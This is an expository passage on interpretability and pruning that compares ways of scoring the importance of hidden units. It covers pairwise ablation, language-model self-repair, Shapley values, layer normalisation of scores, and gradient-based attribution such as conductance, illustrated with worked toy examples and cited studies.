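Methods for explaining predictions disagree in the same way. Wilming and colleagues calculated how much importance popular methods assign to a suppressor in a two-feature problem. Most assign it some, including gradients, permutation importance (which shuffles one feature's values and measures the extra error) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input). Activation patterns and a few other methods that use the correlations in the data assign it none.

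Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the target, so they count any importance given to a suppressor as a mistake. This rule is sensible for a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease, but it is wrong for determining what a model uses, because the best classifier in their problem uses the suppressor.

Later work has tried to remove this credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the conversion from weights to patterns to non-linear models by applying it to a linear approximation around each input. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether removing correlations between features beforehand helps. It mentions lighting as a possible suppressor in photographs, since a model could use the background to correct for how brightly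 an object is lit.

*Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model that uses a suppressor need not perform worse on data without it. If new inputs have no noise, unit F is always 0, unit E equals s, and ablating F changes nothing. F's measured importance therefore depends on the test data.

These studies examine input features. The algebra also applies to hidden units that feed a weighted sum, but the studies do not show how many units in trained networks act as suppressors.

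### Removing two units at once

Ablating units in pairs can reveal interactions. For the duplicates A and B, the separate losses add up to 0 points, but ablating both causes a loss of 50. For the exclusive-or units C and D, the separate losses add up to 100 points, but ablating both causes a loss of only 50. A joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses suggests redundancy, and a smaller one suggests synergy.

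In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ablated pairs of units in a small network that classified 94.6 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. Its first hidden layer had only 20 units. Ablating unit 12 alone reduced accuracy by 44.5 points, while ablating any one of four other units had almost no effect. Ablating units 4 and 16 together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, and this excess was the largest of any pair. With units 12 and 19 both ablated, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it still recognized when either one alone was ablated.

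They interpret such results as redundancy, but counting correct answers can produce the same pattern even when the units are not redundant. Suppose the correct digit's score leads the next highest by 1.0, and two units contribute 0.6 each to this lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer is still right. Removing both makes the lead −0.2, so the answer is wrong, even though the units may respond to entirely different strokes. Measuring the lead itself would avoid this problem, because the two units' effects on it add up in this example.

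Ablating two units together can also improve accuracy on a class by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating unit 5 alone raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points and ablating unit 10 alone raised it by 0.45, but ablating both raised it by 5.16.

Meyes and colleagues also tested whether VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, could recover from losing filters if it was trained further. They removed a quarter of the filters in one of its two most sensitive layers and retrained it for one epoch. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among its five highest-scoring answers, returned to within 1 percentage point of the original. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80 per cent of the filters in such a layer, retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points. The network could therefore learn to do without the filters, but this doesn't show that they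 were redundant beforehand, because retraining changed the remaining weights.

### Later layers that compensate

Language models can partly make up for a missing component without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded the logit of the model's preferred next word (its score before conversion to a probability).

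The study compared the resulting drop in the preferred word's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit, calculated from the model's output weights. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also lose input they might need, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. When one layer's attention heads were removed, the attention heads of a later layer often contributed more. Some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the logit also lowered it less.

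In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If a layer contributed 1.0 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Dropout can't be the cause, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so it remains unclear how strongly models compensate for the loss of a single neuron.

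Compensation differs from ordinary redundancy because the backup unit may do nothing until it is needed. Suppose units H and J both output 1 for class inputs and 0 for others, a later unit K computes ReLU(J − H), and the readout uses H + K. In the intact network, K is always 0, so it has no mutual information with the label, and ablating it doesn't change the output. If H is ablated, K outputs 1 for every class input and accuracy stays the same. K's backup role can't be detected from activations recorded in the intact network.

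A related effect occurs in language models that are working normally. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to their shared running sum. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to a class even though the next layer largely removes what it contributes.

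To test whether the later layer reacts to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the earlier contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. When they doubled it, the next layer's output opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the removed contribution, especially in early layers. They caution that removing a contribution puts the model in a state that does not occur in ordinary use, and that this response may be separate from the normal correction. GPT-2 supports the second point, because it shows no systematic correction between neighbouring layers, yet McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work that found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small.

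### The cost of testing groups

Removing groups of units is the most direct remedy, but the number of groups grows quickly. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three, and each group requires its own run over the test data. Guyon and Elisseeff note that finding the best subset of variables is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Researchers therefore usually search greedily, changing one unit at a time. Forward selection starts with no units and repeatedly adds the most useful one. It can miss the exclusive-or pair, because neither C nor D helps until the other is present. Backward elimination starts with all units and repeatedly removes the least useful one. It would keep C and D and drop one of the duplicates A and B. For 512 units, a complete elimination takes about 131,000 runs.

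Searching for the most damaging removals, as Zhou and colleagues did for each scene class, has the opposite weakness. It misses duplicate units, because removing just one of them does no harm.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total gain among the members of a team. For unit j in a layer of n units, the value is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

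Here S runs over all groups that exclude unit j, |S| is the number of units in the group, and v(S) is the performance gained by keeping only that group. For two units, the formula averages what a unit adds alone and what it adds when the other is present.

The table applies it to the invented pairs, with the gain measured as accuracy above 50 per cent. All losses are in percentage points.

| Pair | Difference between averages | Loss without each unit alone | Loss without both | Shapley values |
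|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (duplicates) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| C and D (exclusive-or) | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| E and F (noise cancellation) | 1 and 0 | 50 and 25 | 50 | 37.5 and 12.5 |

Shapley values give credit to every unit the readout uses, including F, and they always add up to the total gain. But they are a poor guide to pruning on their own, because duplicates and exclusive-or units get the same value. An engineer can delete one duplicate without reducing the gain, but deleting either exclusive-or unit would reduce it.

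An exact calculation has to cover every possible group of units, which is about a million groups for 20 units and about 10¹⁵⁴ for 512. Researchers can instead estimate the values by adding units in random orders, but 1,000 orders of 512 units still require 512,000 runs.

The result also depends on how v is defined. In the two-feature problem that Wilming and colleagues analysed, one common version of v replaces missing features with random draws and measures the change in the model's output. The suppressor then gets credit in proportion to its weight. Another version divides up the explained variance using each feature's own correlation with the target, so the suppressor gets no credit.

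### Splitting information into parts

Partial information decomposition separates the cases that Shapley values confuse. It divides the information that two units, T₁ and T₂, provide about the label Y into redundant information R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergistic information S:

I(T₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(T₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(T₁, T₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

If no part can be negative, these equations have only one solution in each of the three invented cases. The duplicates have 1 bit of redundant information, and the exclusive-or pair has 1 bit of synergistic information. In the noise-cancelling pair, E has 0.5 bits of unique information, and the other 0.5 bits are synergistic.

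In general, though, the three equations don't determine the four unknowns. If each unit provides 0.5 bits and both together provide 0.8, the redundant information could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 bits. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy to get a single value, and different definitions can give different values.

Larger groups are much harder because the number of parts rises from four for two units to 18 for three and 166 for four. Estimating the parts also requires data on how often each combination of activations occurs. Even if each unit is only on or off, the 20-unit layer that Meyes and colleagues studied has about a million possible combinations, while the network's training set had 60,000 images.

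Amjad and colleagues propose using the decomposition to rate neurons, with low importance for those that carry only redundant information, but they leave the calculation to future work. They suggest that unique information may matter more in deep layers and synergistic information more in shallow ones. The decomposition would still describe only how a layer's activations relate to the label, so it would count information that later layers never use.

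## Why scores from different layers cannot be compared

Redundancy and synergy complicate comparisons between units in the same layer. Ranking units from all layers together adds another problem, because both the scores and the damage from ablation change with depth. Later layers contain more class-specific units, which fill the top of the ranking. Early units mostly respond to general features that many classes share, such as edges, so they rank near the bottom even though the class-specific units depend on them.

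Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rose with depth in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and that ablating units in early layers did more damage than ablating units in later ones in all three of their networks. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) studied a VGG-16 network that they had trained further to recognize 200 species of birds. They removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn and ranked them by how much the loss changed. Here too, the median map tended to matter less in deeper layers, although every layer had some important maps and some unimportant ones.

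### Why single units become more informative with depth

In a network without shortcuts around layers, each layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer, so a layer as a whole can lose information about the label but cannot add any. Single units in later layers can still be more informative than earlier ones, because a unit can combine information that several earlier units carry jointly.

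This happens with the invented exclusive-or units C and D, which are informative only together. Two units in the next layer combine C and D, and each of these later units is on for half of the class inputs and for no others, so it provides 0.31 bits by itself. Ablating one of the later units lowers accuracy by 25 points, because the network still recognizes half of the class inputs. Ablating C or D lowers it by 50 points, even though C and D have lower scores.

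### A relation that reverses

Scores can rank units well by importance within every layer but poorly across the whole network. Suppose a researcher scores two units from each of two layers and removes the units one at a time.

| Unit | Layer | Score | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 5 points |
| Q | 1 | 0.2 | 8 points |
| R | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 points |
| S | 2 | 0.7 | 1 point |

Within each layer, the unit with the higher score matters more, but across all four units the rank correlation between score and damage is −0.6. Deleting the two units with the lowest scores would remove P and Q, the two whose removal does the most damage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

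### Ranking the whole network and ranking each layer

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* tests both kinds of ranking on fully connected networks. Amjad, Liu and Geiger used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes). Their main networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and those for CIFAR-10 had four of 250 to 500 units. For each setting, they trained 50 copies from different random starting weights, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

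The researchers reduced each activation to one bit, which for a ReLU unit records only whether it is on or off. From these bits they computed each unit's entropy, its mutual information with the label and its Kullback-Leibler selectivity. They then ablated units cumulatively, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores, and compared the network's accuracy with what it was after ablating the same number of randomly chosen units.

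When units from both layers of the MNIST networks were ranked together, low scores did not identify dispensable units. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy did about as much damage as removing 101 random ones. In networks trained with dropout, removing the 101 lowest-entropy units left accuracy 51 points lower than random removal did. Mutual information was similarly unhelpful, and Kullback-Leibler selectivity was no better than chance in a FashionMNIST network.

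The 51-point gap is weak evidence about individual units. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit, and entropy followed the same pattern. Removing the 100 lowest-scoring units therefore eliminated nearly all of the first layer and left the second with almost no input. Removing units at random leaves about 50 in each layer.

Ranking each layer separately gave much better results. The table compares accuracy after removing 80 of the 100 first-layer units with accuracy after removing 80 random units from the same layer.

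| Network | Score | Lowest 80 removed | Highest 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | Mutual information | +21.9 points | −47.4 points |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, weight penalty | Kullback-Leibler selectivity | +15.2 points | −30.7 points |
| MNIST, sigmoid, weight penalty | Mutual information | +10 points | −11 points |

A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with its input sum. For the sigmoid networks in the table, Amjad and colleagues replaced activations with their averages instead of with zero.

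In ReLU networks, scores and damage agree partly because of how both are measured. A unit's mutual information cannot exceed its entropy, so a unit that is rarely on must score low, and setting it to zero changes little. In the third layer of one CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 units appeared to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Any score that separates inactive units from active ones would have produced this result, whether or not it measured information about the classes.

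### Where ranking within a layer fails

The good results were mostly limited to ReLU networks without batch normalization. For sigmoid networks, they depended on how the network was trained and on what value replaced a unit's output. In an MNIST network trained with dropout, zeroing the 80 first-layer units with the lowest entropy left accuracy 42.8 points lower than zeroing random ones. One possible reason is that a sigmoid unit that always outputs nearly 1 has no entropy once its output is reduced to one bit, yet setting it to zero greatly changes the sums in the next layer.

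The same problem can affect ReLU units. In the second layer of a wider CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the units had zero entropy because they were always on. Removing these units reduced accuracy, so Amjad and colleagues suggest that the size of the units' activations carried information that a single bit could not represent, as with the invented unit V.

When batch normalization and dropout were combined, units' scores had little connection with how much accuracy fell when they were removed. Removing the 80 first-layer units with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity from an MNIST network was no better than removing random ones, and removing the highest 80 lowered accuracy by only 13 points. In an earlier version of the work, Amjad and colleagues report that batch normalization left more units active and individually informative in the deeper layers of CIFAR-10 networks. They suggest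 that these layers became more redundant, so which units were removed mattered less.

Redundancy also hid the value of high-scoring units in ordinary ReLU networks. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, the order in which units were removed made little difference. In the 500-unit fourth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the 100 highest-scoring units were enough for full accuracy. But they were not necessary, since about 250 of the highest-scoring units had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify.

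In very small layers, the relation between selectivity and importance can reverse. Amjad and colleagues used dropout to train a FashionMNIST network with only 20 units in each hidden layer. Removing first-layer units with low Kullback-Leibler selectivity hurt performance more than removing random units, while removing highly selective units hurt it less. They suggest that a layer this small needs units with information about several classes and has too few units for many to specialize in single classes.

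### Whether pooling explains the earlier negative result

Amjad and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox reconciles their results with the earlier finding that class information is a poor or even negative predictor of importance. The paradox could arise here because selectivity rises with depth while damage falls. However, Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation between selectivity and damage within each layer of their convolutional networks. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

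Pooling scores from different layers may have strengthened the negative correlation for CIFAR-10, but it cannot fully explain it, because the relation is also negative within layers. Mutual information appeared somewhat related to damage in the very early and very late CIFAR-10 layers, but not enough to make it a good predictor in general.

The two studies may disagree about single layers because they tested different networks and scores. The convolutional networks used batch normalization, which also weakened the relation in the fully connected networks. Zero ablation also favours mutual information over the selectivity index. Setting a rarely active unit to zero barely changes its output, and such units have low mutual information but often a high selectivity index.

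Pooling is a better explanation for the result from the digit network that Morcos and colleagues tested. Like Amjad and colleagues' MNIST networks, it had two fully connected hidden layers of ReLU units. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 when the layers were pooled, but it could be more strongly positive within each layer. Morcos and colleagues give layer-by-layer results only for the convolutional networks, so this remains a plausible guess.

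Reversals also occur with scores that do not use classes. In *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) silenced units in selected layers of ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, and compared the change in loss with several pruning scores. One score used the size of the weights, and another, called Taylor, used gradients to estimate the change in loss.

| Score | Dataset | Average correlation within layers | Correlation with layers pooled |
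|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | CIFAR-100 | 0.271 | −0.247 |
| Size of weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.289 | −0.187 |
| Taylor | CIFAR-100 | 0.292 | −0.157 |
| Taylor | CIFAR-10 | 0.409 | 0.080 |

Pooling does not always make a ranking worse. In the bird classifier that Molchanov and colleagues studied, the correlation between mutual information and damage averaged 0.28 within layers and was 0.35 across the whole network. Whether layers can share a ranking therefore depends on how the score and the damage vary with depth in a given network.

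### Normalising scores within a layer

Engineers often want a single ranking so that they can decide how many units to remove from each layer. A common remedy is to normalise the scores, which means rescaling them separately for each layer before combining them. *Towards thinner convolutional neural networks through Gradually Global Pruning* (2017) divides each score by the layer's average. Molchanov and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the sum of squares:

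normalised score of unit j = s_j / √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²)

Here s_j is the unit's raw score and n is the number of units in the layer.

Some raw scores need such a correction because a layer's activation scale is partly arbitrary. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying all activations in one layer by 10 and dividing their outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But the change also multiplies every difference between class averages in that layer by 10, which could move the whole layer to the top of the ranking. Dividing by the layer's average cancels this effect. Scores such as d′ and the ROC area don't depend on scale, so normalising them can only remove other differences between layers.

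Molchanov and colleagues measured how normalising the scores changed their correlation with damage. The table shows two scores for the bird classifier and one for AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Score | Average within layers | Pooled, raw | Pooled, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | Mutual information | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| VGG-16, birds | Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
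| AlexNet, ImageNet | Size of weights | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Normalising helped both scores in VGG-16. In AlexNet, however, the raw weights already reflected real differences in importance between layers, and normalising removed them.

### What normalising cannot repair

Dividing by a layer's average gives every layer an average score of 1, regardless of how well the network works without that layer. In the invented example, P and Q get scores of 0.67 and 1.33, while R and S get 0.92 and 1.08. The rank correlation with damage improves from −0.6 to 0.4, but P still has the lowest score, although removing it lowers accuracy ten times as much as removing R. The layers now have the same average score, even though the average damage is 6.5 points in layer 1 and 0.75 in layer 2, a difference that the activation-based scores could not reveal.

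Other formulas imply different assumptions about how important each layer is. If all n units in a layer have equal scores, dividing each score by the square root of the layer's sum of squared scores gives 1/√n. A unit in VGG-16's first layer, which has 64 feature maps, then gets 0.125, and one in its last convolutional layer, which has 512, gets 0.044. Early maps tend to matter more in the bird classifier, so the higher scores in narrow layers may explain some of the improvement. Rescaling each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes most of the effect of width, and the pooled correlation for mutual information was then only 0.27.

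The best formula can also change from one dataset to the next. Sun and colleagues tested a score based on the curvature of the loss in ResNet-32. Dividing by the square root of the sum of squares gave the highest pooled correlation of any option on CIFAR-100 (0.541) but the lowest on CIFAR-10 (0.186). An engineer can't know which formula to choose without measuring the damage.

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues criticise the 2016 method for assuming that all layers are equally important. They report that it fails in networks with skip connections, which carry activations around one or more layers. This is probably because such networks can do without some layers much more easily than others.

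Comparing layers requires a measurement of how each one affects the output. An engineer can remove different numbers of units from one layer at a time and record the accuracy, but this takes many runs. An engineer can also multiply activations by gradients. *Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of scores that does this. If a layer's activations double and its outgoing weights halve, the gradients with respect to those activations also halve, so the product stays the same.

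Even gradient-based scores may not share a common scale across layers. In the bird classifier, the Taylor score's correlation with the damage caused by removing a feature map averaged 0.73 within layers, but was only 0.14 when raw scores from all layers were pooled. The score averages over the positions in a map, whereas removing the map affects all of them at once. In VGG-16's standard design, maps in the first layer have 256 times as many positions as those in the last convolutional layer, so the average probably understates the importance of early maps.

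## Tracing importance back from the output

Gradients take later layers into account, whereas activation-based scores assume that a researcher can judge a layer without them. This assumption can fail even for two units in the same layer. Consider a small network with new units A and B (unrelated to the duplicates of the same names). Unit A outputs 4 on class inputs and 0 on all others. Unit B outputs 3 on class inputs and 2 on all others. The network then computes

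output = ReLU(0.1A + 2B − 4)

The output is 0.4 + 6 − 4 = 2.4 for class inputs and 0 + 4 − 4 = 0 for all others, so the network distinguishes the class by a gap of 2.4.

Unit A has a selectivity index of 1, and unit B has 0.2. The difference between averages is also larger for A, by 4 to 1. But setting A to zero reduces the gap to 2.0, while setting B to zero reduces it to 0, because the sum for class inputs falls to −3.6 and ReLU turns this into 0. Unit B matters more because its outgoing weight is 20 times as large. As with the glare unit in the ski-resort classifier, this can't be seen from the activations.

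In *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, He and Xiao (2023) sort activation-based pruning criteria by how many layers they consider. Some use only the layer that contains the unit, while others also use a neighbouring layer. ThiNet, for example, keeps the units that best reconstruct the next layer's activations. Looking one layer ahead is enough for A and B, but in a deep network the next layer's activations may themselves have little effect on the output. A few criteria therefore consider every layer up to the output.

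### Propagating scores through the weights

*NISP*, by Yu and colleagues, introduced neuron importance score propagation, which calculates a unit's importance as the weighted sum of the importances of the units it feeds. This rule follows from an upper bound on the damage that removing units can do.

The bound relies on a property of common activation functions called Lipschitz continuity, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a constant C times as much:

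|σ(x) − σ(y)| ≤ C |x − y|

For ReLU, C is 1. A layer f first multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, so a change in its inputs can change its outputs by at most

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |W| |x − y|

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying this to each later layer in turn bounds the effect on the final response layer, the last layer before the classification. Yu and colleagues weight the changes there by the importance s_n of each final unit. For a given input, the total weighted change is then at most a constant times

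Σ r_i |x_i|

The sum is over the removed units i, and x_i is the activation of unit i. The factor r_i is a sum over all paths from unit i to the final units, where each path contributes the product of the absolute values of its weights, multiplied by the importance of the final unit it reaches.

The last step replaces the total size of each unit's activations over the dataset with one upper limit that holds for all units. Only r_i then differs between units, so removing those with the lowest r_i gives the smallest bound. A single backward pass can compute these values layer by layer:

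s_k = |W|ᵀ s_(k+1)

Here s_k contains the scores for layer k, and W contains the weights from layer k to layer k + 1. In the small network, if the output has an importance of 1, A scores 0.1 and B scores 2, which correctly ranks B above A.

### What the bound leaves out

The last step discards the size of the activations. A unit that is never active would outrank B if its outgoing weight were 3. The ranking also depends on each unit's scale, which is arbitrary. If B's activations were multiplied by 100 and its outgoing weight divided by 100, the output would be the same, but B's score would be 0.02, below A's 0.1.

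Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the score can't distinguish a unit that supports a class from one that counts against it. It also hides cancellation between paths. Suppose a unit feeds two active units with weights of 1, and these feed the output with weights of 1 and −1. Small changes in the first unit don't affect the output, but score propagation gives it an importance of 2.

The bound can also far exceed the actual damage. Before the last step, the bound for unit B on a class input is 2 × 3 = 6, but the output can fall by only 2.4 because ReLU stops it at zero.

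### Ranking each layer independently

To test whether propagation helps, Yu and colleagues compared it with a baseline that ranks each layer independently. Both methods used Inf-FS, which ranks features by how much they vary and how they correlate with one another. Score propagation applied Inf-FS only to the final response layer and traced the scores back to earlier layers, while the baseline applied it to every layer. Propagation therefore still starts from activation statistics, but takes them from a layer close to the output.

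Researchers removed half of the units in every layer of a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, then trained the network further. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point when they chose the units by score propagation. It fell much more with the baseline, though still less than when they removed units at random.

They also built similar networks with different numbers of convolutional layers and, before any further training, measured how much pruning changed the activations of the units left in the final response layer. With the baseline, this error grew sharply with depth, more so when they removed half of the units than when they removed a quarter. Score propagation always produced a smaller error than the baseline.

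The error measure somewhat favours score propagation, because it weights each final unit by the same importance score that propagation starts from. The baseline did not score units by their response to a class, so the experiment tests independent ranking in general, not the selectivity index. Yu and colleagues also decided in advance what share of units to remove from each layer, so they did not test whether propagated scores can be compared between layers.

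The starting scores mattered too. Accuracy fell much more when Yu and colleagues ranked the final units by the size of the weights and propagated those scores instead.

### Gradient times activation

Another approach traces importance back separately for each input, using gradients instead of absolute weights. The simplest score is

score = a × ∂F/∂a

where F is the network's output for the input, a is the unit's activation, and ∂F/∂a is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, use its absolute value to estimate the effect of setting a unit to zero. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way from a down to zero.

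This score keeps much of the information that score propagation discards. An inactive unit gets zero regardless of its weights, effects along different paths can cancel, and rescaling a unit doesn't change its score. Before the absolute value is taken, a positive score also means that the unit raises the output.

On a class input, the estimate for unit A is 4 × 0.1, or 0.4, which is exactly how much the output falls when A is removed. The estimate for unit B is 3 × 2, or 6, but removing B lowers the output by only 2.4. The estimate is too high because it is calculated as if the output kept falling until B reached zero, when in fact the output reaches zero once B has fallen to 1.8 and then stays there. The order is still right in this case, but in other networks such an error could put a unit above one that matters more.

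The importance score can also be too low. Suppose a unit with an activation of 2 feeds an output that can't exceed 1. A slight change in the activation leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and the importance score are both zero. Yet removing the unit lowers the output to 0. This problem, called saturation, can affect a classifier's probabilities, which barely change with any one activation when the network is nearly certain. Researchers therefore often use the class score from before the network converts it to a probability.

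Other methods use the gradient without the activation. *Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) averages a class score's gradient over all positions in a feature map. It applies this to the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to recognize animals, using 10,000 images. The resulting rankings of units correlated at 0.82 on average between images of the same class and at 0.08 between images of different classes. The gradients therefore reflect something fairly stable about how later layers compute a class score. But like the scores in *NISP*, they can be large for an inactive unit.

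### Conductance

Conductance avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and change it gradually into the actual input x. Along the way, they add up the changes in the output that pass through the unit. For a unit with activation y, the formula is

conductance = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

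The sum runs over the input features i, such as pixels, and α is the fraction of the path covered. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this equals

conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂α) dα

In practice, this means taking small steps, multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation, and adding the products.

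Suppose A and B are both zero at the baseline and rise in proportion to α. The output is ReLU(6.4α − 4), so it is zero for the first 62.5 per cent of the path. Only the remaining 37.5 per cent contributes to the scores, so A gets 0.1 × 4 × 0.375 = 0.15 and B gets 2 × 3 × 0.375 = 2.25. These scores add up to the whole output of 2.4. This property, called completeness, holds for every layer that all paths to the output pass through.

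Conductance does not match the ablation results exactly either. Removing A lowers the output by 0.4, but A's conductance is 0.15. No complete score could match the effect of removing each unit here, because those effects add up to 2.8, which is more than the output.

The result also depends on the baseline, much as ablation depends on the replacement value. If the path starts from a typical non-class input, with A at 0 and B at 2, the output rises steadily from 0 to 2.4, of which A gets 0.4 and B gets 2.0. This baseline is useful for finding what distinguishes the class from other inputs, whereas a black image shows what distinguishes an input from no image at all.

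### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and distributes it backward, one layer at a time, without following a path between two inputs. A simple version divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's activation times its connecting weight.

On a class input, A contributes 0.4 to the sum and B contributes 6, so A gets one sixteenth of the relevance of 2.4, or 0.15, and B gets the remaining 2.25. These values equal the conductances from the first baseline, but they depend on giving the constant −4 no share of the relevance. If the constant is assigned −4, A and B get 0.4 and 6, the same as with gradient times activation.

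Dhamdhere and colleagues say the method is based on conservation, meaning that no positive or negative evidence is lost between layers. CRANE applies relevance propagation to language models to find language-specific neurons.

A method that works back from the output can still fail to reflect what the later layers do. Khakzar and colleagues cite evidence that one variant of relevance propagation highlights the same parts of an input even after the network's weights are randomised. This evidence concerns input features, but it is a reason to test a variant before using it to score hidden units.

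The table compares the scores for the small network, using a class input wherever a score depends on the input.

| Measure | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0.2 |
| Difference between averages | 4 | 1 |
| Score propagation | 0.1 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.4 | 6 |
| Conductance, both units initially at zero | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| Conductance, starting from a non-class input | 0.4 | 2.0 |
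| Relevance, leaving out the constant | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| Output lost when the unit is set to zero | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Khakzar and colleagues rank units from all layers together. They argue that completeness makes this fair, because the scores in each layer add up to the amount the output would fall if the whole layer were set to zero. This gives the scores a common unit of measurement, which activation-based scores lack, but they still do not reliably predict ablation damage. For example, duplicate units can each receive a share of the output. Tracing importance back from the output therefore helps with the assumption about later layers, but not with the assumption that each unit can be judged alone.

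### How well these scores predict ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet images. For each image, they ablated the ten filters with the highest scores, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's score for the predicted class fell. They ran a similar test with 100 sentences on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The table shows the average correlations between the scores and the effect of ablation.

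| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Internal influence averages the gradient along the path but leaves out how much the unit's activation changes. Leaving this out can reverse the sign, which explains the negative correlation in the sentiment classifier.

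Gradient times activation did best, but Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this partly an artifact of the test, because removing one unit at a time is close to what a gradient measures. In a test with several units, they ablated filters in order of conductance until the image classifier changed its answer, which took an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters.

They also tested whether the scores identify filters that predict a class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes and trained a simple classifier for each set on the few filters with the highest average scores for any of its classes. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69 per cent for filters chosen by conductance and 47 per cent for those chosen by activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88 and 60 per cent. The filters with high conductance were therefore more informative about the class as well as more important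 to the network.

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues made a similar comparison by keeping a few units and silencing the rest. They used the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units. For each of five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they ranked the units either by their average gradient for the class or by their average activation on it. They then looked for the group of units that let the network find the most images of the class.

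The full network recognized an average of 46 per cent of each class's images. The best groups of units chosen by activation recognized 57 per cent, and the best chosen by gradient recognized 81 per cent, both without false detections. Removing units can improve recognition because some support competing classes. As few as 1 per cent of the units, chosen by gradient, could match the full network, while groups chosen by activation needed at least half of the units.

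Both studies use a weak version of the activation-based approach. They rank units by their activation on an image or class, without subtracting their activation on other classes, so a unit that is highly active on every image can rank highest. Contrasting class and non-class inputs would remove such units and might have narrowed the gap, but it would still rank A above B in the small network.

### Adding class losses to intermediate layers

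A compromise is to trace importance back from an output closer to the layer. Zhuang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination-aware Channel Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, attach extra classifiers at evenly spaced points in an image network. They judge the units before each point partly by how well the classifier there can recognize the image.

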